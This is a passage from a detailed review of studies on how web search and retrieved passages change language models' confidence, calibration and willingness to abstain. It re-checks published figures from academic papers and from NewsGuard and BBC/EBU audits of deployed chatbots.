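One measure is the confidence a model states. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025), a study of web search in GPT-5 and Claude models, asked each model for a short answer and a number between 0 and 1, where 1 meant complete certainty. This works with any chatbot, but the model generates the number as text, so it may depend on the wording of the request. Kale tried two wordings on 100 questions, and the two sets of numbers correlated at 0.84 to 0.88.

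Another measure is agreement among repeated samples. The researchers ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and calculate how often the most common answer appears:

agreement = (samples that give the most common answer) / (all samples)

If a model answers the room 404 question 16 times and gives "CERN" 12 times, its agreement is 0.75. Sampling 16 answers takes 16 times as much computing as sampling one, and agreement can be high even when the answer is wrong, since a passage that suggests one wrong answer could make all 16 samples agree on it.

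The last measure, token probability, requires access to the probabilities a language model assigns to every word or symbol that could come next. In a multiple-choice test, researchers can take the probabilities of the option letters and rescale them to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.30, B 0.10, and C and D 0.05 each, with the rest spread over other text. Its confidence in A is then 0.30/0.50 = 0.60.

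Confidence figures from different measures are not comparable. When a model's probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1 across four options, the highest can't be below 0.25, so a confidence of 0.27 means the model has almost no preference. But if a model states its confidence as 0.27, it is reporting that its answer is probably wrong.

### What calibration error leaves out

Expected calibration error is the usual summary of how far confidence departs from accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width. In each bin, they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, ignoring its sign. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

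ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*) × |accᵦ − confᵦ|

Here *N* is the number of answers, *n*ᵦ is the number in bin *b*, and accᵦ and confᵦ are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin.

A more direct measure comes from Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*. Their mean confidence on incorrect predictions uses only the wrong answers:

mean confidence on errors = (sum of confidence over wrong answers) / (number of wrong answers)

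The invented figures below show how the two can move in opposite directions. A model answers 100 questions in each condition and states the same confidence every time.

| Condition | Right | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Mean confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| With passages | 90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

With passages, calibration error rises because the model becomes too cautious, while its confidence in its wrong answers falls. Calibration error includes right answers and ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy, so a rise in it does not show that passages made the model more confident in its mistakes.

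Some studies also report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a model's confidence in each answer and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better. A model that always stated a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25, and one that always stated 1 would score its share of wrong answers. The score therefore depends on accuracy as well as confidence, and does not isolate confidence in wrong answers either.

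### A small model with search and with code

Xuan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters, in three settings: using only what it had learned in training, with a search tool and instructions for using it, and with the same tool after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for searching and answering correctly. They averaged the model's stated confidence only over questions it got wrong in all three settings, so that each average covered the same questions.

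| Setting | NQ: right | NQ: confidence on errors | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 15.5% | 0.879 | 18.7% | 0.859 |
| Search, by instruction | 34.3% | 0.901 | 22.4% | 0.911 |
| Search, after training | 43.1% | 0.948 | 27.4% | 0.967 |

Confidence in errors rose at each step on both Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA. Xuan and colleagues compared the settings with *t*-tests, but they report a significant difference only between no search and search after training, and they don't give the *p*-values or the number of questions. Those two settings differ in the model's parameters as well as its access to search, and training that rewards right answers without penalising confident errors could raise confidence on its own. When only access to search changed, confidence in errors rose by 0.022 on NQ and 0.052 on HotpotQA, and these rises may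 be due to chance.

The rise in confidence also needs to be compared with the change in accuracy, since a well-calibrated model becomes more confident in its errors as it gets more questions right. On NQ, search by instruction raised accuracy by almost 19 percentage points and confidence in errors by only 2. If the model was similarly confident in its other errors, the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy narrowed from over 0.7 to under 0.6, even if it was completely certain of every right answer it gave with search. On HotpotQA, the gap stayed at about 0.7. The NQ figures suggest that the model was still badly overconfident with search, but less so overall than without it. Xuan and colleagues, however, describe a marked deterioration in calibration.

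The average covers only questions that the model always got wrong, so it excludes any question where search results turned a right answer into a confident wrong one. It therefore can't show how confident the model was in the mistakes that search caused.

The same model became less confident in its errors on mathematics problems when it could run code. On the 500 problems in MATH-500, mean confidence on errors fell from 0.971 without code to 0.913 with it and 0.890 after training. On two sets of competition problems, it fell from 0.968 to below 0.88. Here too, the reported significant difference is between the model without code and the trained model. Xuan and colleagues suggest that code produces visible error messages, while a search nearly always returns something.

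This contrast is less informative than it looks, because the researchers tested search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics. The difference may come from the subject rather than the tool. Confidence in mathematical errors also started at about 0.97, so it had little room to rise. Before training, access to code lowered the model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.4% to 48.6%, so some loss of confidence would have been appropriate.

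Different training can reduce this overconfidence. Xuan and colleagues added a reward to the model's search training for stating high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. Its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.699 to 0.286, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 27.4% to 29.2%.

### Adding passages that do not help

Search changes accuracy and confidence together, which makes it hard to tell whether a rise in confidence is justified. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by starting with a passage that contained the answer and adding two more passages. They tested two open-weight 8-billion-parameter models on NQ and Bamboogle, a set of multi-step questions.

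Average stated confidence and calibration error both rose when the two extra passages were irrelevant, and also when they were on topic but did not answer the question. These passages contained no evidence for the answer, so the models had no good reason to become more confident. When the extra passages supported a wrong answer, the models' sources disagreed, but confidence stayed about the same and calibration got much worse.

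This is good evidence that unhelpful text can raise stated confidence, but the averages cover both right and wrong answers. The comparison also has no closed-book condition. Because the models always had a passage with the answer, it does not show what happens when search returns only insufficient passages.

Instructions can affect calibration as well as abstention. Liu and colleagues prompted models to ignore irrelevant passages and rely on their own knowledge when the passages conflicted or did not help. This lowered average calibration error in all four models tested compared with a basic prompt, from 0.411 to 0.314 for Llama 3.1 8B.

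### Do GPT-5 and Claude become overconfident?

Kale's study is the main source of figures for more recent proprietary models. In August 2026, Kale asked four models 783 questions about facts that predate their training cut-offs, such as who held a post in a given year. The models answered once without web search and once when they could make up to two searches. Each cell in the table gives the figure without search, then the figure with it.

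| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% → 84.6% | 0.10 → 0.27 | 0.11 → 0.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% → 74.7% | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.17 → 0.33 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% → 90.7% | 0.10 → 0.17 | 0.15 → 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% → 86.8% | 0.08 → 0.21 | 0.16 → 0.41 |

With search, accuracy and calibration error both rose for every model. Kale concludes that all of them became systematically overconfident, but overconfidence alone can't explain calibration errors this large, because the more accurate a model is, the less overconfident it can be.

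To see why, suppose that a model is overconfident in every bin. Confidence can't exceed 1, so the gap in each bin is at most 1 − accᵦ. Averaging over the bins gives:

ECE ≤ Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*) × (1 − accᵦ) = 1 − accuracy

GPT-5 is right 90.7% of the time, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.093 of its calibration error, and only if it states complete certainty every time. Its calibration error is 0.17, so at least 0.077, or nearly half, must come from bins in which its confidence was lower than its accuracy. The other models' errors also exceed their limits, which are 0.154 for GPT-5-mini, 0.132 for Sonnet and 0.253 for Haiku, though Haiku's does so only barely. These limits hold for any number of bins.

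For comparison, the Qwen model that Xuan and colleagues trained to search had an accuracy of 43.1% on NQ and a calibration error of 0.528, just under its limit of 0.569. This is expected, because its stated confidence is about 0.95 whether it is right or wrong.

Taken at face value, the Brier scores show even more strongly that GPT-5 and Sonnet were underconfident with search. If GPT-5 had stated complete certainty in every answer, it would have scored 0.093, less than a third of the reported 0.29. Wrong answers can account for at most 0.093 of the score, so right answers must account for at least 0.197. GPT-5's average confidence was therefore at most 0.78 in its right answers and at most 0.80 over all answers, well below its accuracy. The same calculation for Sonnet gives an average confidence of at most 0.72, against an accuracy of 86.8%.

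Kale's scoring method doesn't resolve the conflict. The models received the same request for an answer and a confidence number in both conditions, and a program checked the answers against a list of accepted ones. String matching marks some answers incorrectly, but the limit still holds if the accuracy and calibration figures use the same marks.

The two sets of figures may not describe the same answers. Another of Kale's tables covers the 655 questions on which GPT-5 chose to search when it could. Without search, it had answered 237 of these correctly. Even if it got all of the other 128 questions right, its accuracy without search would be 46.6%, not 75.5%. With search, it answered 524 of the 655 correctly, so its overall accuracy could be at most 83.3%, not 90.7%. At 83.3% accuracy, overconfidence alone could just about produce a calibration error of 0.17.

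Search more than doubled GPT-5's correct answers on those 655 questions, but its effect on confidence is unclear. GPT-5 may have been overconfident with search or far too cautious, depending on which table is correct. The paper does not report average confidence in the wrong answers, which would show whether search inflated that confidence.

### When almost every answer is wrong

Calibration error is a better measure of confidence in wrong answers when a model gets almost everything wrong, because few right answers contribute to it. This was the case for GPT-4o on *BrowseComp* (Wei, Sun and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025), a set of questions about hard-to-find facts. Web browsing raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 0.6% to 1.9% and its calibration error from 69% to 82%. The rise in calibration error must therefore come almost entirely from higher confidence in wrong answers. GPT-4o also got nearly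 the same questions wrong with and without browsing, so a change in which questions it missed can't explain much of the rise.

The same paper reports an accuracy of 51.5% and a calibration error of 91% for Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that browses the web at length. At that accuracy, overconfidence could produce a calibration error of at most 48.5%, or about 70% in versions of the measure that square the gaps before averaging them and then take the square root. If the reported accuracy and calibration error cover the same answers, the 91% can't reflect overconfidence alone.

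### Stated confidence against agreement

Passages can appear to harm calibration under one measure but not another. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* compares several measures on the same models. The table shows Brier scores without passages and with ten irrelevant ones. The researchers measured agreement across 16 samples per question and used four prompts to obtain stated confidence.

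| Measure | English (Llama) | Chinese (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | 0.127 → 0.192 | 0.250 → 0.261 |
| Stated, one answer, same reply | 0.445 → 0.139 | 0.477 → 0.441 |
| Stated, one answer, separate reply | 0.339 → 0.190 | 0.448 → 0.338 |
| Stated, five answers, same reply | 0.253 → 0.186 | 0.173 → 0.170 |
| Stated, five answers, separate reply | 0.225 → 0.190 | 0.204 → 0.165 |

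Irrelevant passages worsened the score for agreement in both languages but improved the scores for all four kinds of stated confidence. Zhou and colleagues base their further analysis on agreement and similar measures, which generally scored best, and so conclude that irrelevant passages harm calibration. A researcher who had used only stated confidence would have reached the opposite conclusion.

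Neither conclusion is secure. The scores exclude refusals, which rose sharply when all the passages were irrelevant, so they cover different questions in the two conditions. Irrelevant passages could appear to improve calibration only because the model declined the questions on which its stated confidence was least accurate. The one-answer, same-reply measure also gave an odd result in English, where its score was worse when one of the ten passages contained the answer (0.208) than when none did (0.139).

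Even where agreement suggests overconfidence, the passages may not have raised the models' confidence. When the models were given only irrelevant passages, their confidence became more spread out, and their accuracy fell on the questions they were best at answering. They were overconfident because their confidence did not fall as much as their accuracy. Either way, the user gets a wrong answer that the model seems too sure of.

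### Token probabilities on medical questions

Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, measured token probability in nine open-weight models. One test used 2,206 four-option medical exam questions from MedMCQA. In the condition closest to off-topic retrieval, they supplied three explanations from unrelated questions. The table gives the results without documents, then with these three explanations placed before the question.

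| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 (3.8B) | 51.5% → 51.8% | 0.51 → 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60.5% → 45.7% | 0.53 → 0.62 |
| Meditron 70B | 35.5% → 36.0% | 0.40 → 0.43 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38.3% → 32.1% | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.3% → 31.3% | 0.52 → 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% → 23.8% | 0.27 → 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 49.2% → 47.3% | 0.55 → 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.0% → 20.9% | 0.35 → 0.33 |
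| PMC-Llama 13B | 38.1% → 27.0% | 0.53 → 0.31 |

Confidence in wrong answers rose in three models, fell in three and stayed the same in three. Phi-3.5 is the clearest case of inflated confidence in any of these studies. With unrelated documents, its accuracy hardly changed, but its average confidence in wrong answers rose by 0.29. Documents that contained the answer greatly improved its accuracy but had a similar effect on its confidence in the answers it still got wrong, raising it to 0.84. This suggests that Phi became more confident when it had any documents, whether or not they helped it answer correctly.

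Qwen2.5 72B became more confident in its errors while its accuracy fell by almost 15 points, so its higher confidence was not justified either. The smaller Qwen2.5 14B hardly changed. PMC-Llama, a model trained on medical text, became much less confident. Neither size nor model family predicts the effect in this small group.

The Llama 3.1 results are weak evidence. The 8B model did slightly worse than random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time. The 70B model's accuracy fell to about 21% in every condition with documents, even when a document contained the answer. The prompt format probably caused this drop.

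Xuan and colleagues compared confidence only on questions that a model got wrong in both conditions, but Ozaki and colleagues did not. For models whose accuracy changed a lot, some of the change in confidence could come from getting different questions wrong. That is less likely for Phi, given how much its confidence rose. The models also could not abstain, and the probabilities only compare the four answers. A model might strongly favour one of them and still say "I don't know" in an ordinary conversation.

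### When search improves judgements of certainty

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports a result that seems to contradict the others. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) labels many findings in its reports as low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers removed these labels from 300 statements and asked models to supply them. With search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 48.7% to 89.3%.

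Lacombe and colleagues also scored the labels from 0 to 3 and calculated how far a model's average score was above the scientists' average. Search lowered this excess from 0.066 to 0.030 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.265 to 0.097 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Overestimates and underestimates cancel out in this measure, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's excess was small even when it chose the wrong label for over half the statements.

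This test measures how well a model estimates other people's confidence, not how confident it is in its own answers. A model could state complete certainty that the scientists had low confidence. Search may also have made the task trivial. The IPCC prints the confidence label in brackets at the end of each of these statements, so a search that found the original sentence would also have returned the label. The paper reports no check for this.

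In the same paper, Gemini 2.5 Flash without search overestimated the scientists' confidence by 6% when it answered immediately and by 21.3% when it could use 384 tokens of reasoning first. If reasoning alone can change a model's judgement of certainty this much, a comparison of confidence with and without passages should keep the amount of reasoning the same.

### Confident wording after false passages

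Most users never see a probability, so the wording of an answer may affect them more. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) hand-scored the wording of GPT-4o's and Llama 3.1 8B's replies to 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Hedged replies scored 0, neutral replies 1 and assertive replies 2.

For questions that a model had answered correctly closed-book, Yigit-Sert compared wrong answers after three false passages with wrong answers after three "clean" passages from Wikipedia. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score was 1.607 points higher with the false passages for GPT-4o and 1.591 points higher for Llama.

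They probably reflect the baseline more than inflated confidence. Since no average can exceed 2, GPT-4o's errors with clean passages averaged at most 0.393. The published rates imply 28 such errors, so at least 17 of them scored 0. The study counted any reply that failed to state the correct fact as wrong, which would include "The passages do not say". Many of the hedged errors may therefore have been abstentions. If so, the false passages mainly replaced abstentions with definite wrong answers, and the study provides little evidence that GPT-4o became more confident in wrong answers it would have given anyway.

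The false passages also differ from insufficient search results because Llama 3.1 8B was instructed to write them in a confident, encyclopedic tone and contradict the correct answer. A model that copied their claims could easily have copied their tone. The author assigned every confidence score, and the paper describes no second rater and no attempt to hide from the author which passages the model had been given. The figures for GPT-4o are based on 42 errors with false passages and 28 with clean ones. The analysis excluded every question that a model got wrong closed-book, so there is no closed-book baseline for confidence in errors.

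## Testing models that run their own searches

In most experiments so far, researchers chose the passages. Many chatbots now decide whether to search, what to look for and when to stop. Most of the models tested abstain slightly less often on unanswerable questions when they have a search tool. The average fall is 2 or 3 percentage points with Wikipedia search and about 6 with web search. Chatbots also almost stopped declining questions about the news between 2024 and 2025, as web search became standard, but the audits that recorded this can't show that search caused the change.

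### What the search tool changes

A tester who supplies the passages can give every model the same text, but when models run their own searches, what they read depends on whether and how they search. Asked about room 404, one model might answer from training without searching, while another might reword its query until it finds the CERN story. Comparing results with the tool on and off therefore measures the effect of being able to search, and the results include both questions on which the model read passages and questions on which it read none.

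That mixture can hide a large effect. In the main test of this kind, Xie and colleagues counted the searches that six models made on the questions they handled correctly. The models averaged 0.62 searches per question. Mistral Small averaged 0.236, so it did not search at all on at least 76% of those questions.

Comparing results on all the questions with the search tool on and off is safer than looking only at the questions on which a model searched, because the model chooses when to search. Xie and colleagues' document counts for five models imply that each retrieved about twice as many documents for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones. A tester who also wants to know how the passages affected the answers can save the retrieved text and give it to the same model again as fixed passages.

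### Questions, models and judge

Xie and colleagues assembled 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Of the unanswerable ones, 146 have unknown answers (who won the 2030 football World Cup?), 192 rest on a false premise (how many eggs do tigers lay?) and 256 leave out essential information (what is the capital of Georgia, which could be the country or the US state?). The researchers matched these with answerable questions of similar wording and length, such as how many cubs a tiger gives birth to. The test therefore covers questions that no search can settle, but not ordinary questions for which a search returned poor passages.

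Nine models answered every question with and without search. They could search up to ten times per question, and each search returned three 100-word chunks from a 2025 copy of Wikipedia.

Some failures are easy to recognise. When asked who was playing when the shooting started, Llama 3.2 3B replied without search that it needed to know which shooting. After one search, it named Damageplan, the band on stage during a shooting in Ohio in 2004. Kimi-K2 said without search that nobody has established a location for Atlantis, but after one search it gave the coordinates of a rock formation in Mauritania.

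GPT-4o-mini judged the replies. In a sample of 100, it disagreed with a human annotator on 16, and in 10 of those it labeled a reply an abstention when the annotator did not. Such errors matter little if they are equally common with and without search, but they may not be, because the judge's instructions include a separate rule for search. Normally, a reply that expresses enough uncertainty counts as an abstention, but under the search rule it doesn't count if it still tries to answer. "I'm not certain, but probably Tbilisi" could therefore count as an abstention without search and as a failure to abstain with it, which would exaggerate the effect of search. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

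### Checking the 12.8% fall

The table gives the percentages without search, then with it.

| Model | Right, answerable questions | Abstained, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.5 → 71.7 | 53.5 → 47.6 |
| o4-mini | 62.5 → 73.2 | 52.3 → 49.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 62.2 → 72.5 | 50.0 → 50.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 60.7 → 72.1 | 52.8 → 52.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 62.2 → 72.8 | 53.3 → 51.2 |
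| Hermes3-3B | 35.0 → 54.2 | 60.8 → 27.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.3 → 64.2 | 53.5 → 49.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 → 71.3 | 52.0 → 48.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 56.1 → 67.5 | 54.1 → 53.2 |
| Average, as published | 55.5 → 68.8 | 54.7 → 47.7 |

Xie and colleagues report a 24.0% rise in answer accuracy and a 12.8% fall in abstention accuracy. These are relative changes. In percentage points, answer accuracy rose by 13.3 and abstention accuracy fell by 7.0.

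The published starting average for abstention is also slightly too high. The nine figures in the column sum to 482.3, which gives an average of 53.6% and a fall of 5.9 points:

482.3/9 = 53.6 and 429.3/9 = 47.7

The cause may be the Hermes row, which shows a closed-book average of 60.8%, although its results for the three kinds of question average 65.4%. But even with that correction, the overall average would be 54.1%.

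A bigger problem is that Hermes accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total fall. Leaving it out gives:

(482.3 − 60.8)/8 = 52.7 and (429.3 − 27.5)/8 = 50.2

Abstention fell by an average of 2.5 points for the other eight models. It barely changed for Kimi-K2, Qwen3-235B-Instruct and Mistral. The number of searches doesn't explain the differences between models. Qwen3-235B-Instruct retrieved more documents for the unanswerable questions than any of the other four models with published counts, but its abstention rate fell by only 0.3 points. Size doesn't explain Hermes's larger drop either, since Llama 3.2 3B is equally small and its rate fell by only 4.4 points.

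Removing Hermes also changes which questions seem to be affected.

| Kind of question | Abstained, all nine models | Abstained, without Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 65.0 → 60.4 | 63.1 → 63.5 |
| False premise | 69.6 → 60.7 | 67.8 → 64.1 |
| Underspecified | 27.7 → 22.0 | 27.1 → 23.2 |

On questions with unknown answers, the other eight models abstained as often with search as without it. Abstention fell only on questions with a false premise or a missing detail. Even without search, models answered almost three-quarters of the questions with a missing detail when they should have abstained.

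The paper reports no significance tests. GPT-4o-mini's fall is about 37 of the 594 unanswerable questions. By McNemar's test, this is significant unless the model's behaviour changed on more than about 350 of them, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The fall for o4-mini is about 20 questions, which would be significant only if its behaviour changed on about 100 or fewer.

### The web lowers abstention more than Wikipedia

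Xie and colleagues repeated the test on six of the models, excluding Hermes, with three other sources of documents: a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, a noisy collection of web text called C5 from which they removed all Wikipedia text, and live web search. The first row averages the same six models' results without search.

| Source | Right, answerable questions | Abstained, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
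| No search | 59.8% | 52.5% |
| Wikipedia, 2025 | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Wikipedia, 2018 | 71.1% | 47.9% |
| C5 | 70.1% | 50.1% |
| Live web | 72.3% | 46.5% |

When the models searched the live web, abstention fell in all six, by 4.2 to 7.9 points. This is better evidence than the headline average because it doesn't depend on any single model. Live search is also closer to how people use chatbots.

However, some of the extra answers may not have been mistakes, because a question labelled unanswerable can later become answerable. Xie and colleagues removed one such question, about the death of a television character who was still alive when the original dataset appeared. They acknowledge that their questions can go out of date, and a newer answer would appear first on the web.

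With C5, the models abstained as often as they did with current Wikipedia, but they kept searching when the results were poor. This raised the token count per correct response to 3.6 times as much, counting the tokens a model writes, a quarter of the tokens it reads and 500 tokens per search. The abstract's statement that noisy retrieval makes over-searching worse refers to this increase, not to a change in abstention.

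### More searches, more reasoning and longer conversations

In another experiment, researchers raised the limit on o4-mini's use of its built-in search tool in steps from 0 to 19 searches. Its abstention rate on unanswerable questions fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. Overall accuracy, the average of the scores on answerable and unanswerable questions, rose from 57.4% with no search to 60.9% with a limit of three, then slipped to 60.1% with a limit of 19.

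The evidence that reasoning makes this worse is weak. At low, medium and high reasoning effort, o4-mini abstained on 46.6%, 46.2% and 45.4% of the unanswerable questions, a difference of about seven questions from low to high. In the main test, it abstained on 49.2% at its default effort, so differences between runs or set-ups are larger than the supposed effect. The paper also describes abstention as falling steadily from GPT-4o-mini to the reasoning model o4-mini to a "deep research" version that searches at length. But with search switched on in the main test, o4-mini abstained slightly more often than GPT-4o-mini.

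Earlier turns in a conversation also affected abstention, at least in GPT-4o-mini, the only model whose results the paper shows. The researchers kept the last question fixed and put up to eight others before it. The model became less likely to abstain on the last question when the earlier ones were all answerable, while its abstention rate held steady or rose slightly when they were all unanswerable. The paper reports no matching conversations without search, so this may be a general effect of conversation history. Testers can avoid it by starting a new conversation for every question.

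### When the results suggest there is no answer

Xie and colleagues also asked whether abstention depends on what the search returns. They had GPT-4o-mini label each retrieved document as negative if it gave a reason to abstain, for example by pointing out that a question rests on a mistake, and positive otherwise. They then grouped the unanswerable questions by the mix of documents each model had found.

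| Documents retrieved | Abstained, range across six models |
|---|---|
| Only positive | 16–20% |
| At least as many positive as negative | 36–57% |
| More negative than positive | 72–84% |
| Only negative | 89–99% |

The pattern is strong and appears in every model, but it does not show that the documents caused the abstentions, because the researchers did not assign documents to questions. Articles about Atlantis tend to say that nobody has found it, but a model probably learned this in training and might abstain with or without the search. Few documents would mention that "the shooting" could mean many events, but models seldom abstain on underspecified questions even closed-book. The kind of question could therefore produce much of this pattern by itself. Closed-book abstention rates for the same four groups would help settle this, but the paper doesn't give them.

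The label "positive" is also misleading. The paper describes positive documents as supporting an answer, but the labelling prompt tests only whether a document gives a reason to abstain, so an irrelevant document would also count as positive. The 16–20% is therefore the abstention rate when no search result gave a reason to abstain, whether or not the results supported an answer.

The number of questions in each group is also unclear. According to the table's caption, one column gives each group's share of the questions, but the values add up to about 200%. They look more like the proportion of negative documents in each group.

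A second experiment comes closer to testing cause and effect. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write ten short encyclopedia-style documents for every question, each explaining why the information was unavailable, and added them to the Wikipedia collection. Abstention on the unanswerable questions rose in all six models, by 3.6 points on average, while correct answers to the answerable questions fell by half a point. The effect of reading such a document is probably larger, since the search would often have ranked the new documents too low for the model to see.

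### Prompts that allow abstention

Changing the instructions had a much larger effect than changing the documents. One prompt warned that the question might be unanswerable and told the model to explain briefly and reply "I don't know" if so. With current Wikipedia, this raised average abstention on unanswerable questions from 50.2% to 60.2%. Adding five worked examples raised it to 63.4%. Having the model first classify the question as answerable or unanswerable in a separate step raised it to 61.5%.

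All three averages are well above the 52.5% that the same models reached without search or these prompts. The average gain was 11.5 points, while right answers to the answerable questions fell by 1.6 points. Some models had larger drops. The first prompt raised Llama 3.3 70B's abstention rate by 17 points but lowered its accuracy by 5.5 points.

The worked examples may have inflated the results of the method that used them, because they include a question about the US president in 2050 and one about the capital of the moon, which closely resemble questions in the test. The researchers also didn't try the new prompts without search, so search might still lower abstention when a prompt allows models to abstain, by as much as before or by less. The results show that a developer can more than offset the fall in abstention with a sentence or two of instructions, at least for inherently unanswerable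 questions.

### Refusals in NewsGuard's audits

The most widely quoted figures on deployed products come from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares audits of ten leading chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025, each using ten false claims from the news. According to Euronews (2025), the auditors put each claim to a chatbot as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a malicious prompt meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

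Over the year, the share of prompts that the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, and the share of replies repeating the false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard attributes both changes to web search. It says chatbots that used to cite a training cut-off or avoid sensitive topics now answer from whatever they find online, including sites that propagandists have set up for chatbots to find.

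The third possible outcome, correctly debunking the claim, also became more common. NewsGuard (2025) reports in a press release that the combined rate of false claims and refusals fell from 49% to 35%, so correct debunks must have risen from 51% to 65%. The 31-point drop in refusals was matched by a 17-point rise in false claims and a 14-point rise in debunks.

The split looks very different if the comparison ends one month earlier. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) covers 11 chatbots and a different set of claims.

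| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Declined | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Between August 2024 and July 2025, refusals fell by 26 points and false claims rose by 2, so correct debunks replaced nearly all the lost refusals. False claims then jumped by 15 points in a single month. The choice of claims is a more likely cause of that jump than web search, which the chatbots did not acquire that month, because each audit uses only ten claims and some are much harder to check than others.

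Perplexity's results also count against NewsGuard's explanation. The Decoder reports that Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 but repeated false claims almost half the time a year later, one of the sharpest declines in the audit. Perplexity has searched the web since its launch in 2022, so adopting search can't explain its decline. Possible causes include changes in the quality of its search results, its model, or the difficulty of the claims.

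NewsGuard's scoring also makes the audits a poor test of abstention. Every claim was false and could be debunked, so NewsGuard always counted a refusal as a failure. That is reasonable for the neutral question, but a developer may want the model to decline a malicious prompt.

### What the BBC and EBU counted

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, found a similar fall in refusals in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. The assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. The report cites NewsGuard's audits as evidence of the same trend.

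The earlier study doesn't provide a baseline without search, because search was part of the test in both rounds. Owen (2025) reports for Nieman Lab that the BBC gave the assistants access to its website in the earlier study and asked them to use BBC articles where possible.

The fall in refusals also comes entirely from Gemini, which made 12 of the 13 refusals in the first round and none in the BBC's part of the second. The other three assistants made one refusal between them each time, and the second was Copilot's. Between the rounds, the researchers switched from paid to free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and from an unspecified Gemini model to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A new model, or a decision by Google to let Gemini discuss more topics, could explain the whole fall.

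Unlike in NewsGuard's audits, quality improved as refusals fell. In the BBC's own results, the share of responses with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. Gemini, which had stopped refusing, also improved most on accuracy, with significant errors falling from 46% to 25% of its responses.

Most of these questions had answers that a good assistant could find, such as how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The toolkit that BBC/EBU published with the report lists refusing a legitimate news question as a fault. A refusal rate near zero on such questions is therefore mostly good, but it doesn't show what the assistants do when the answer is missing. The evaluators did find cases where it was missing, including one where a BBC journalist complained that Gemini filled a gap with explanation when the accurate reply was that nobody knew.

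### Why before-and-after figures fall short

Between any two of these audits, the companies changed their models, their instructions and their rules on sensitive topics, and the auditors changed the questions or the product versions, so search is only one of the differences. To isolate the effect of search, an auditor would have to ask the same product the same questions in the same week, with search on and off. Kale did this with GPT-5 and Claude models, but used only factual questions that had answers.

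The 2026 audits don't fill the gap. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January, but its public summary gives no refusal rate. The EBU does not seem to have repeated its study, and it was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

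NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that NPR and NewsGuard ran in July 2026. Six chatbots, all with web access, answered 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, and debunked about three-quarters of them. The chatbots were not tested without search, and the scoring would put a plain "I don't know" in the same category as repeating the story. The test also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. A search engine failed a question if every relevant link on its first page of results repeated the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often.

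NPR also checked which sources the chatbots cited. Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. Those sites may have caused the failures. But a story that few reliable outlets have covered would be harder to debunk and would also fill the search results with such sites, so the link could exist even if the sites didn't affect Claude's answers.

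## Testing the proposed explanations

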